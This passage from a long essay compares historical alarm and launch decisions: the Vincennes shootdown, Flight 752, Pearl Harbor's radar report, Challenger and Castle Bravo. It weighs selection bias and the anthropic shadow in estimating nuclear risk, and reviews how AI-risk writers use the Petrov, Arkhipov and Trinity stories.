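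Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone. The *Vincennes* computer was right, unlike the one Petrov is famous for doubting. The sailor who reported the descent had the correct altitude on his own screen. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigators thought that stress and his certainty that the plane was an F-14 had led him to distort the data unconsciously, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

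The recordings also show how quickly memory can go wrong. In the first interviews, three days after the shooting, several sailors remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, and one said he couldn't get the figure out of his mind. The aircraft was actually at almost 13,000 feet. It passed through 7,800 feet only as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. At least one man had apparently remembered a real number and attached it to the wrong moment. The witnesses from B-59 had no recording to check their memories against, and their accounts came out more than 30 years later.

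The official defence of Rogers is open to doubt because the Navy investigated itself. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American archive of diplomats' recollections, places the cruiser in Iranian territorial waters, although its radio warnings gave its position as international waters. The first public account was also badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor.

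Earlier incidents had given the Navy reasons both to fire early and to take more care around airliners. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the USS *Stark* by mistake, and afterwards the Navy told its captains that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the reasons for Rogers's decision. In June 1988, less than four weeks before the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, another American warship ordered a British Airways flight to turn, which brought it dangerously close to a second civilian aircraft and led to a formal protest and a letter of apology. The case for firing early was fresh in Rogers's mind, but nobody had given his ship a simple way to tell airliners from attackers.

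### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukraine International Airlines Boeing 737 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian forces were expecting an American counterstrike. The unit had not properly realigned its radar after moving its missile battery. The error was 107 degrees, according to an Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post, so an aircraft leaving the airport would have seemed to come from a completely different direction.

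The operator took the airliner for a hostile target. The Jersey Evening Post reported that the crew could not communicate with their command centre and fired twice without approval from senior officers. Investigators found a rule that should have stopped them, but with the link down, obeying it would have meant waiting while they believed an attack was on its way. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*, the plane crashed about six minutes after take-off, so the operator can have had only a few minutes to decide. Petrov, by contrast, had a working telephone and rang the next command post twice.

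The operator trusted a faulty instrument, which is the mistake that Petrov avoided. But the evidence about what happened inside the battery is much weaker than the evidence from the *Vincennes*, because it comes from the state that fired the missiles. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* summarises the 285-page official report, which attributes the shootdown to misidentification. Ukraine's foreign minister called that report a cynical attempt to hide the true reasons, according to a Reuters story carried by Sawt Beirut International. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau wrote that Iran had admitted the missile strike only after Canada announced it. Even if the operator made every mistake in the report, his superiors may have had reasons to let him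 take the blame.

### The radar report before Pearl Harbor

At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, army privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott saw an unusually large echo at the Opana radar station in Hawaii. It came from Japanese aircraft on their way to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. About 18 minutes later the two men telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot, replied, "Don't worry about it."

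Tyler explained himself soon afterwards to the first official inquiry, the Roberts Commission, in *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*. He had been on duty at the centre only once before and said he had not known what his duties were. He was the only officer there. The controllers who normally directed the fighters were absent, and the men who plotted aircraft on the board had gone to breakfast. He thought the morning's work was a drill. Nobody had told him that American B-17 bombers were due from the mainland, but he had heard a radio station on his way to work in the small hours and taken it as a sign that they were coming.

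His guess was reasonable, since a flight of B-17s was due that day. Like Petrov, he received an alarming report from a new system, compared it with what he knew, and concluded that it had a harmless explanation. But he had a little over half an hour and didn't use it to consult anyone. Two trained majors, Bergquist and Tindal, could have judged the report better, and he told the commissioners that he had phoned neither of them.

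According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, the Army's board of inquiry said that Tyler had taken responsibility by assuming authority and should bear the consequences. The Army later promoted him to lieutenant colonel anyway, for his combat record. In an early report, reprinted in the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Hearings*, Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote that proper handling of the radar report would have given the Army and Navy sufficient warning. He also wrote that the officer had mistaken the planes for aircraft from the carrier *Enterprise*, which differs from Tyler's sworn account.

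Knox's claim about the warning is a counterfactual, and Tyler's testimony weakens it. He agreed under questioning that nothing had been ready that Sunday. Half an hour might have been enough to man guns and get some fighters into the air, though nobody can say how much of the damage this would have prevented. DocsTeach's *Radar Plot from Station Opana, Pearl Harbor, Hawaii* puts the American losses at more than 2,400 casualties, 188 aircraft lost or badly damaged, and eight battleships. Blaming all of that on Tyler is no fairer than crediting Petrov with the survival of the world. Tyler said he didn't feel guilty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kermit A. Tyler dies at 96* (2010).

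### The objection to launching *Challenger*

Arkhipov's admirers praise him for objecting when his captain was about to do something terrible. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, made a similar objection to the next day's launch. They had more evidence than Arkhipov and much more time, but they lost the argument. The shuttle broke up after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

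The engineers were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of each booster. Cold makes rubber stiff, and a stiff seal is slower to close a gap. The coldest seal on any earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for the morning was about 26°F (−3°C). In a test described by the Online Ethics Center, a seal lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But the flight record was less clear, because one of the worst leaks so far had come on one of the warmest launches.

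The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published testimony from nearly everyone who took part in that evening's telephone conference. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, at first recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that such a rule might delay the launch until April. Thiokol's representatives then asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and talked for about 30 minutes.

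During the break Roger Boisjoly, who knew the seals well, showed his managers photographs of soot that had leaked past the seals on the coldest earlier flight. His colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend a launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

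NASA normally required contractors to prove that a launch was safe. Lund told the commissioners that Thiokol's staff had found themselves trying that evening to prove that the motor would fail, which they couldn't do. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his fears, he had no figures. The physicist Richard Feynman, one of the commissioners, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held during the launch.

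Other people still had about 12 hours to intervene before the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy during the break. But Mulloy and his superior treated the matter as settled at their level and did not tell the two officials at the top of the launch chain. The commissioners thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

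In the famous version of the B-59 story, a rule that three officers had to agree stops the torpedo from being fired. Thiokol had something close to such a veto, since Hardy would not launch without its consent, but its managers consented under pressure. Arkhipov probably had no veto, but if the accounts that credit him are right, his captain listened. Boisjoly was no less brave or persistent than Arkhipov. An objector needs someone in authority who will act on the objection, and stories about lone heroes usually leave that person out.

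Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, also objected that morning, telling NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of thick ice on the launch pad. NASA launched anyway. The commissioners criticised that decision too, although they found that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous and that the ice had not caused the accident. Few people now tell the story of Rockwell's engineers. If the seals had held, Boisjoly would probably be as little known, although his argument would have been just as good.

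The seals also show how selecting cases by their outcome can hide a danger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident printed two graphs of seal damage against temperature, one with only the flights that had damage and one with every flight. Only the second can show whether cold made damage more common, because it includes the warm flights without damage. Similarly, we can learn little about doubting alarms from a list of officers who were right to doubt them, unless it also includes officers like Tyler, who were wrong.

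### The Castle Bravo test

Experts correctly calculated that the Trinity test would not cause a catastrophe. American scientists later badly miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. They had predicted five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the bomb produced 15.

The error concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Only about 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers counted on to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute little. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium and tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause more reactions. The bomb made far more tritium than its designers had allowed for, and the extra fusion released neutrons that split more of its uranium.

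A critic of the Trinity calculation might have feared this kind of mistake, in which physicists underestimate a reaction in a material they think they understand. Bravo's yield estimate was off by a factor of about two and a half, and an equally large error in a reaction rate would have eliminated the lowest safety factor in the 1946 report. But Trinity's safety did not depend on that safety factor, because the bomb could not have heated the air nearly enough to ignite it.

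The popular version of Bravo also contains errors. The historian Alex Wellerstein has written that the maximum predicted yield was only six megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet's official history, *Castle Bravo* (2013), disputes this, citing a message of 18 February 1954 in which the Los Alamos designers gave the test's scientific leaders both a most probable yield and a much larger upper limit. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had privately assumed that the bomb might exceed 15 megatons and kept aircraft far enough away to allow for that, which may have saved their crews. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for organisations with a stake in Bravo's reputation, but a dated message is better evidence than a later recollection that everyone was astonished.

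The islanders were not as well protected from Bravo's fallout, which reached Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik within hours. The military evacuated all three atolls, but about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the unexpected yield made the fallout worse but did not cause it, because a bomb of the expected size would also have sent up an enormous cloud. They cite a seven-megaton test later in the series whose cloud spread 45 miles wide in ten minutes. They also argue that firing Bravo on a reef filled its cloud with heavy coral debris that soon fell back to earth.

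Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed the fallout on an unexpected shift in the wind. The test's own commanders reported in April 1954 that the forecast had been essentially correct. At the most important heights the wind had differed from the forecast by about ten degrees, a normal error, but in an unfavourable direction. If a normal error could put people in danger, the plan had too little margin. General Clarkson, the military commander, and Alvin Graves, the scientific director, could have waited for safer winds. Conditions had been slightly better on a day just before the test, but their orders forbade firing before 1 March, and Graves complained afterwards about having to work to a fixed date. A schedule had also constrained the team at Trinity, where fallout reached people whom the planners had expected to be safe.

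The harm lasted far longer than the evacuation. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* collects records of the Japanese fishing boat that the fallout reached, the islanders' petition to end nearby testing, and the government's decisions to delay the return to Rongelap because it was unsafe.

### When doubt helps and when it harms

Comparing the four cases that involved an alarm or an unidentified aircraft can separate what the equipment indicated from what people believed.

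| Case | What the equipment indicated | What was really there | What the person in charge believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five American missiles | Probably sunlight on clouds | A false alarm |
| Tyler, 1941 | A large group of aircraft | Japanese attackers | Friendly aircraft |
| Rogers, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with an ordinary code | An airliner | A descending fighter |
| Tehran operator, 2020 | A target from the wrong direction | An airliner | A hostile target |

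Petrov and Tyler both gave a harmless explanation for a worrying report, and only Petrov was right, so advice to trust one's instincts would have failed Tyler. Advice to trust the machine would have helped Rogers and his crew on the *Vincennes*, but not the operator in Tehran, who believed his equipment when he should have doubted it. An officer facing a new alarm can't tell which advice to follow without already knowing whether the machine is right.

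The costs of the two possible mistakes are a better guide. Suppose that *p* is the chance that an alarm is true, *M* is the harm done by ignoring a true alarm, and *F* is the harm done by acting on a false one. Acting is the better bet when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For Tyler, acting meant making a telephone call. If ignoring a real attack was 1,000 times worse than making a needless call, he should have called at any chance of attack above about 0.1%. At that ratio, he should have called even if he was 99% sure that the planes were friendly. The same reasoning applies to the objection to launching *Challenger*. If losing the shuttle was 100 times worse than a delay, a 1% chance that the seals would fail was reason enough to wait, and Boisjoly did not need to prove that they would.

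Petrov's position was different. If he had confirmed a false alarm and his leaders had fired, he would have helped to start a war. If he had dismissed a real attack, the missiles would still have landed, and the Soviet Union could have retaliated with whatever survived. Suppose the first mistake was ten times worse than the second. He should then have confirmed the alarm only if he was more than about 91% sure that the attack was real. At the 50-50 odds he later recalled, he was right to report a false alarm, and he would have been right even if the missiles had been real. This argument assumes that a confirmed alarm might have led to a launch, which Podvig denies.

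Following the formula would not have saved Iran Air 655. Rogers had to weigh the lives on the aircraft against the lives on his ship, so *F* and *M* were of similar size and he needed to be at least half sure of a threat. He was, because his crew had given him false information, which a glance at a console would have corrected. The operator in Tehran needed a working link to his command centre, and Tyler needed to ring a major. A second opinion did not help at Thiokol, because the managers who gave it were under pressure to reach a particular answer.

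These weights are invented, and the cases are too few to show that checking with someone else usually works. A fair estimate of how well people respond to alarms would have to include the unremarkable ones. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the Omani air traffic control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in the week ending 13 July 1988. Warships in the Gulf let almost all such traffic pass without incident.

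All five disasters were also far smaller than a nuclear war. People survived to investigate them and change what had gone wrong, whereas a general nuclear war might leave no one able to do so. After Fogarty's inquiry, for example, the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised better displays on the Navy's cruisers and psychological testing for their operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

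## What survival shows about the chance of disaster

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite the alarms and confrontations that historians have listed as near misses. This record doesn't depend on which cases a storyteller picks, so it is better evidence about the chance of disaster than any collection of stories. How strong the evidence is depends on some arithmetic and on what survivors can learn from their own survival, which is disputed.

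### Three refusals in three stories

Suppose an author collects three stories in which an officer refused to help start a nuclear war, and concludes that officers in that position usually refuse. Call the true share who would refuse *r*. If the author had picked three cases at random, the chance that all three officers refused would be *r*<sup>3</sup>, which is about 73% if *r* is 90% and 12.5% if *r* is 50%. Three refusals would then be nearly six times as likely if *r* is 90% as if it is 50%. The probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another is called a likelihood ratio.

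But if the author tells a story only when the officer refused, all three stories will contain a refusal whether *r* is 90%, 50% or 1%. The likelihood ratio is one, so the stories should not change a reader's estimate of *r*, however many there are. Nobody refused at Trinity, but the same reasoning applies to the good ending it shares with the other two.

Besides the argument about labour repression, Geddes retested two well-known arguments in comparative politics on less selective sets of cases, and both conclusions changed. *Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba, 1994), a textbook on research methods, discusses choosing cases by the suspected cause instead of the outcome. For example, someone studying duty officers could list every alarm a warning centre received over some period, and only then look up what each officer did.

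Collier and Mahoney took a more qualified view of the problem, and selected cases can still be useful, because one case is enough to prove that a kind of situation occurs. The Petrov incident proves that a satellite can report missiles that do not exist, and the voyage of B-59 proves that an exhausted captain who cannot reach his government may have a nuclear torpedo on board.

Selection can hide an officer who wrongly confirmed an alarm, if somebody above him caught the mistake. It could hardly hide a nuclear war.

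### Twenty crises without a disaster

Suppose there have been 20 nuclear crises, each with the same independent chance *p* of ending in disaster. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>, which is about 82% if *p* is 1%, 36% if it is 5%, and 12% if it is 10%.

Someone who began by thinking these three values equally likely should now divide each of the three results by their total. This gives the 1% figure a probability of about 63%, the 5% figure 28% and the 10% figure 9%. This person's average estimate of the risk per crisis falls from 5.3% to about 2.9%. Survival is evidence against the highest figure, but they should still put the chance of disaster in the next 20 crises at 37%.

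Survival is also weak evidence for one low estimate of the risk over another. The chance of getting through 20 crises is 98% if the risk per crisis is 0.1%, and 82% if it is 1%, so survival favours the lower estimate by only 1.2 to one.

The result depends on how many crises there were and on whether they were independent. The table repeats the calculation for the 13 incidents in the Chatham House report, the 37 episodes that Tertrais reviewed, and 20 crises that all depended on a single shared cause.

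| Crises counted | Probability that *p* is 1% | Probability that *p* is 5% | Probability that *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 53% | 31% | 15% |
| 20 | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| 37 | 80% | 17% | 2% |
| 20, all turning on one shared cause | 35% | 33% | 32% |

As with Tertrais's review, adding more crises to the list makes the average crisis look safer but doesn't make the worst ones any less dangerous. Survival limits how high we can reasonably estimate the total risk over the whole period, but it doesn't show how that risk was spread across the crises.

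The last line of the table shows the extreme case in which one hidden fact, such as whether leaders on both sides would always pull back at the end, settled every crisis in advance. Surviving 20 crises would then be no more informative than surviving one. The listed crises were probably linked only in part, because several of them involved the same leaders, forces and plans. Governments also changed their procedures after some of them, so the risk per crisis may have fallen over time, though it won't necessarily stay low.

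The same calculation is a useful check on frightening stories. *Nuclear war anthropics*, a forum post, quotes a 2021 conversation between the podcaster Julia Galef and the philosopher Toby Ord. Galef said she would have put the chance of war at perhaps 25% for many of the near misses, but that with so many estimates that high, the absence of war looked surprising. If ten near misses each carried a 25% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war would be about 6%. With 20 near misses, it would be about 0.3%. Ord agreed that very large totals suggest something has gone wrong with the estimates.

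How much survival should change people's estimate of the risk also depends on how certain they were beforehand. The blog post *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) starts with a 4% chance each year of a crisis as severe as the one in 1962 and a 25% chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war, or a 1% chance of war each year. After 62 years without a war, someone who thought the yearly risk could be anything from zero to 5%, with an average of 1%, should lower that average to about 0.64%, while someone who was already almost certain of 1% should lower their estimate only to 0.99%.

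Dynomight compares this with a dinner guest who has to fire a revolver at his own head. If every revolver in the house is either fully loaded or empty, a guest who survives knows his is empty. If every revolver has bullets in exactly half its chambers, he learns nothing about his by surviving. Dynomight thinks international politics is too complicated for anyone to be sure of a figure like 1%, and so favours a modest reduction.

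### Hellman's estimate

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, published what he thought was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He explained it to students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). He considered only crises over Cuba, so his analysis would underestimate the total risk. He broke the path to war into four steps.

He first looked for events that could have set off a crisis like the Cuban one and found three in 50 years, or 6% a year. They were the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American missile defence system in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a full crisis, so he multiplied by one third and got 2% a year. The remaining steps were from a crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon, and from there to full-scale war.

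There are no historical figures for how often a crisis leads to the first use of a nuclear weapon, so Hellman used estimates from participants in the 1962 crisis, which supported a range from 1% to 50%. He raised the bottom of the range to 10% because the two least worried participants, Kennedy's advisers McGeorge Bundy and Douglas Dillon, had not known about the nuclear torpedoes and had underrated the risk of Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. On his figures, the chance of a crisis like the Cuban one in which somebody uses a nuclear weapon is between 0.2% and 1% a year.

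Hellman calls this a crude way of consulting experts and concedes that some of the witnesses may have been talking about war in general. He also adjusted the optimists' estimates for what they did not know, but not the pessimists'. Kennedy, for example, gave his high estimate without knowing that Castro's hint had horrified Khrushchev.

In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) judged that a crisis like the one in 1962 would have a more than 10% risk of escalating to full-scale nuclear war. He gave this figure after listing 11 dangers, including the submarines, an American spy plane that strayed into Soviet airspace and the American threats to invade Cuba. He wrote that humanity "would not have much chance of surviving 10 crises of comparable severity". The chance of surviving all 10 would be 35% if the risk per crisis were exactly 10%, and 11% if it were 20%, so he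 seems to have had a figure higher than 10% in mind.

He thinks the submarine incident alone justifies his estimate. That is true only if every later step from Savitsky's order to a general war was fairly likely, which historians of B-59 dispute.

Hellman also estimated the risk of a major nuclear war in ordinary times, before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, at about 1% a year, by which he meant between a third of 1% and 3%. He ruled out 10% a year because there had been no such war in 60 years. At that rate, one would expect six, and the chance of none would be one in 400. He ruled out 0.1% a year on different grounds. At that rate, the world should last about 1,000 years, but he expected 10 to 20 crises like the one in 1962 in that time and thought it imprudent to count on surviving them all.

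Survival therefore supports only his upper limit, and his lower limit rests on his judgement of the 1962 crisis. Even that judgement may not be enough, because one such crisis every 60 years, with a 10% chance of war in each, gives a risk of about 0.17% a year, which is closer to the 0.1% he rejected than to the 1% he adopted. He needs either a 20% chance per crisis or a sizeable contribution from other dangers to reach even the bottom of his range. The 60 years without a nuclear war also slightly favour the lower figure, since they had a 94% chance of happening at 0.1% a year and a 55% chance at 1%.

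Over a 78-year life, an annual risk of 0.1% adds up to about 7.5%, and an annual risk of 1% to about 54%. For the war in Ukraine, Hellman raised his estimate to the equivalent of playing Russian roulette once a year, or about 17%. A few years without nuclear war could not refute him, because even at that rate the chance of getting through three years without one is 58%.

### The anthropic shadow

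All these sums assume that if a disaster had happened, somebody would be alive to count it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have left no one to do so, and anyone who looks back will therefore find that none has occurred. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe or record them. *Nuclear war anthropics* asks why Galef and Ord did not mention it. If selection had hidden the histories that ended in war, survivors would find what Galef found, estimates that seemed reasonable individually but too high in total.

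*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) works out the effect for rare natural disasters, using a model from Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). The title refers to the part of possible history that no one could live to observe. In the model, a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability *P*, and humans survive an eruption with probability *Q*. Among worlds that still have people, the share with a past eruption is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

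Their main example sets *P* at 50% and *Q* at 10%. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. An eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with historians, and on one in 11 of these the historians find a past eruption. If they took one in 11 as the true chance, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. As *Q* shrinks towards zero, the error grows without limit, and Ćirković and his colleagues concluded that for events certain to wipe out humanity "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

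They applied this to the safety of particle colliders. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued in 1983 that colliders were safe, because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon with far greater energy for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and his colleagues replied that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. They preferred evidence that does not depend on our own planet's survival, such as the ages of other planets. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had taken this approach in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They reasoned that if sterilising catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier than ours.

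Ćirković and his colleagues said it is generally difficult to learn about man-made dangers from the statistics of deep history. *Nuclear Fine Tuning*, a later forum essay, extended the selection argument to global nuclear catastrophe.

### The reply that the two effects cancel

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The figure of 5.5 shows how far the record will tend to understate a danger whose size is already known. Historians instead know the record and want to estimate the danger. They also know that people have survived, which is more likely if the danger is small.

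In a made-up example, a geological record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which people survived. The chance of surviving an eruption is 10%, as before. One geologist thinks the chance of an eruption in each period is one in 11, and another thinks it is 50%.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 50% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | About 280 to 1 for 1 in 11 |
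| The record contains one eruption, given that people survived | 10% | 39% | About 4 to 1 for 50% |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | About 72 to 1 for 1 in 11 |

The shadow is the ratio of four to one in favour of the more dangerous world. Survival outweighs it, and the final ratio of 72 to one in favour of the safer world is exactly what the geologists would have got by counting eruptions and ignoring survival. Thomas shows that the two effects always cancel in this way, because once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance that people survived them no longer depends on how likely eruptions are. The blog post *Anthropics made easy?* applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. Survival was more likely if the Cold War was safe, so our survival is some evidence that it was.

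Thomas responds to the worry that we could not have observed our own extinction by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, a Martian who has learned Earth's whole history and whose own planet faces no such danger. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. But they know the same facts about Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why they should draw different conclusions from them.

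*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post by Toby Crisford, makes a similar case with a bet. One revolver fires 999 times in 1,000, and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, fires it at himself and, if he survives, plays a second round. He has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds if he plans to keep the same revolver, and about one in 1,000 if he plans to swap. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which revolver he had picked, he should not care whether he kept it or swapped. One commenter objected that people who could not have observed the alternative need a different calculation, but later wrote that he no longer endorsed the argument.

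Thomas explains why survival could be evidence when the three stories of refusal are not, using an example much like the one about centenarians and vitamins. A researcher who sought out ten people because they had reached 100 would learn almost nothing about the effect of their diet, but would learn a good deal by picking ten young people at random and finding that all of them reached 100. Famous refusals are like the first group. Nobody picked the Earth because it had survived, though anyone asking the question must be on a planet that has.

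Crisford found that the shadow would return if we assumed that there are a very large number of inhabited planets and that we are a random sample of the observers living at the same stage of their planet's history as we do. If the group also includes observers who lived earlier, the shadow disappears. Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, had argued in an earlier book that this kind of reasoning is scientifically respectable only when its conclusion does not depend much on which group is chosen.

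The critics currently have the better case, mainly because ignoring survival leads to bad bets, but the theory is unsettled. Thomas admits that his analysis relies on a disputed principle about when people should match their beliefs to known chances that also affect how many people will exist. Some writers have continued to use the shadow. In *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), written before Thomas's paper, Turchin argued that the shadow hides how close the Earth may be to a natural catastrophe that a small human action could trigger.

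### Disasters that would leave historians

Even if the shadow is real, it would not hide most nuclear disasters. The filter is complete only when an event leaves nobody to write about it. In the blog post *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (mutually assured destruction), Jeff Kaufman pointed out that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have killed billions but left many people alive. The strength of the filter for such a war depends on how today's population compares with what it would have been afterward.

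Suppose that a war would have left a quarter as many people alive today. Compare a Cold War with a 50% chance of such a war to one with a 1% chance. Without any filter, the fact that peace held favours the safer version by almost two to one. The filter is at full strength if we treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who would be alive under either outcome. Peace then still favours the safer version by 1.25 to one, and that ratio would fall to one only if the war left no survivors.

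A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* argued that if near misses had often led to war, many possible histories should contain a damaged world with living people in it, and we might expect to be in one of those. Another replied that survivors of a nuclear war would have fewer universities and less time for such questions, so the people who discuss them would still mostly live in peaceful histories. This is a fair point about who joins the discussion, but a survivor would still know that there had been a war.

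Survival filters out practically none of the smaller events. If B-59 had fired its torpedo, or an accident had set off a single warhead near a city, almost everyone alive today would still be here and would know about it. The absence of any such event in a crisis since 1945 therefore counts fully as evidence, whatever one thinks of the anthropic shadow. Of the steps that could have led from Savitsky's order to a general war, all those up to and including the explosion near the American ships would have left witnesses. We cannot estimate from history the chance that a first nuclear explosion between two nuclear powers would grow into a general war, because there has never been such an explosion.

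Of the three feared disasters, only Trinity's would have left nobody alive, but the dispute over the anthropic shadow makes almost no difference there because the test was a single trial. Even if the chance of igniting the air had been 10%, we would have had a 90% chance of surviving, so our survival is weak evidence about the risk on any theory. Stars give physicists better evidence, which the anthropic shadow doesn't affect because astronomers would survive seeing a distant star burn up in a flash.

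## How writing about AI uses the three stories

People who write about AI seldom discuss what survival proves. They use the three stories at candlelit ceremonies, in award citations, in arguments about military computers and in the name of a proposed measure of risk. They draw quite different lessons from the stories, some of which the historical record cannot fully support.

### Ceremonies, awards and arguments

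Since 2014 some readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, have marked Petrov Day, 26 September, with small gatherings at which they read aloud by candlelight. Their text, James Babcock's *Petrov Day Ceremony*, runs from the discovery of fire to the AI models of 2025. According to the text, Arkhipov "was alone in refusing" to launch, and humanity might have wiped itself out without people like him and Petrov. The participants then turn to AI, and infer from the history of nuclear weapons that nobody can be certain AI will turn out safe.

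LessWrong also runs online games on Petrov Day. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* describes that year's game, in which two teams of "generals" had launch buttons and two other players played Petrov. Every hour the Petrov players had ten minutes to decide what to report about incoming missiles, and the rules forbade them to speak to anyone. When one warning showed an absurdly large attack, they chose not to trust the sensors, having read the generals' public messages. The game reproduces the solitary Petrov of the retellings, but the real Petrov had a telephone and rang the next command post twice.

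The Future of Life Institute gave its second award to Petrov, a year after Arkhipov's. Its announcement (Future of Life Institute, 2018) quoted its co-founder Anthony Aguirre, who said most people "might not have been alive were it not for him". At the ceremony, the mathematician Hannah Fry said that as algorithms take over more decisions, it is sometimes crucial to keep a human in the loop. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had called Arkhipov "arguably the most important person in modern history" (quoted in Stamper). CSER's *Arkhipov Family awarded Future of Life Award* (2017), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, repeats almost word for word Davey's sentence crediting Arkhipov with preventing nuclear war single-handedly. The Future of Life Institute's overview, *Future of Life Award*, makes a weaker claim about Petrov, that his judgement "may have prevented a nuclear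 strike".

Writers on military AI treat Petrov's story as a warning about automation. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses his decision to warn armed forces against relying on AI. Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025) argues for a "Petrov's Law" on AI in military command. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a false alarm from a neural network could be devastating because people can't easily explain how it reaches its decisions. Cuthbertson's *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (2025) opens an argument about regulating AI with the night at Serpukhov-15.

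Trinity appears less often. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) dates the age in which humanity can destroy itself from the Trinity test, and ranks AI as the largest risk of the coming century. Tegmark and three colleagues have proposed a "Compton constant" for AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers who had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition also made nuclear comparisons in July 2026. Leo Gao likened the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

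Most of the lessons come down to four claims:

- A single person can matter at a branch decision.
- People at such moments usually hold back.
- Human judgement should stay in the loop, so that no machine acts on its own conclusion.
- Developers should calculate the chance of catastrophe before they act.

### That one person can matter

This claim needs only one real case in which someone's choice changed the odds of a disaster, and Petrov's is good enough. However many other safeguards existed, confirming the alarm would have been more dangerous than dismissing it. Arkhipov's case is weaker because the witnesses disagree, though in two of the accounts he stopped Savitsky.

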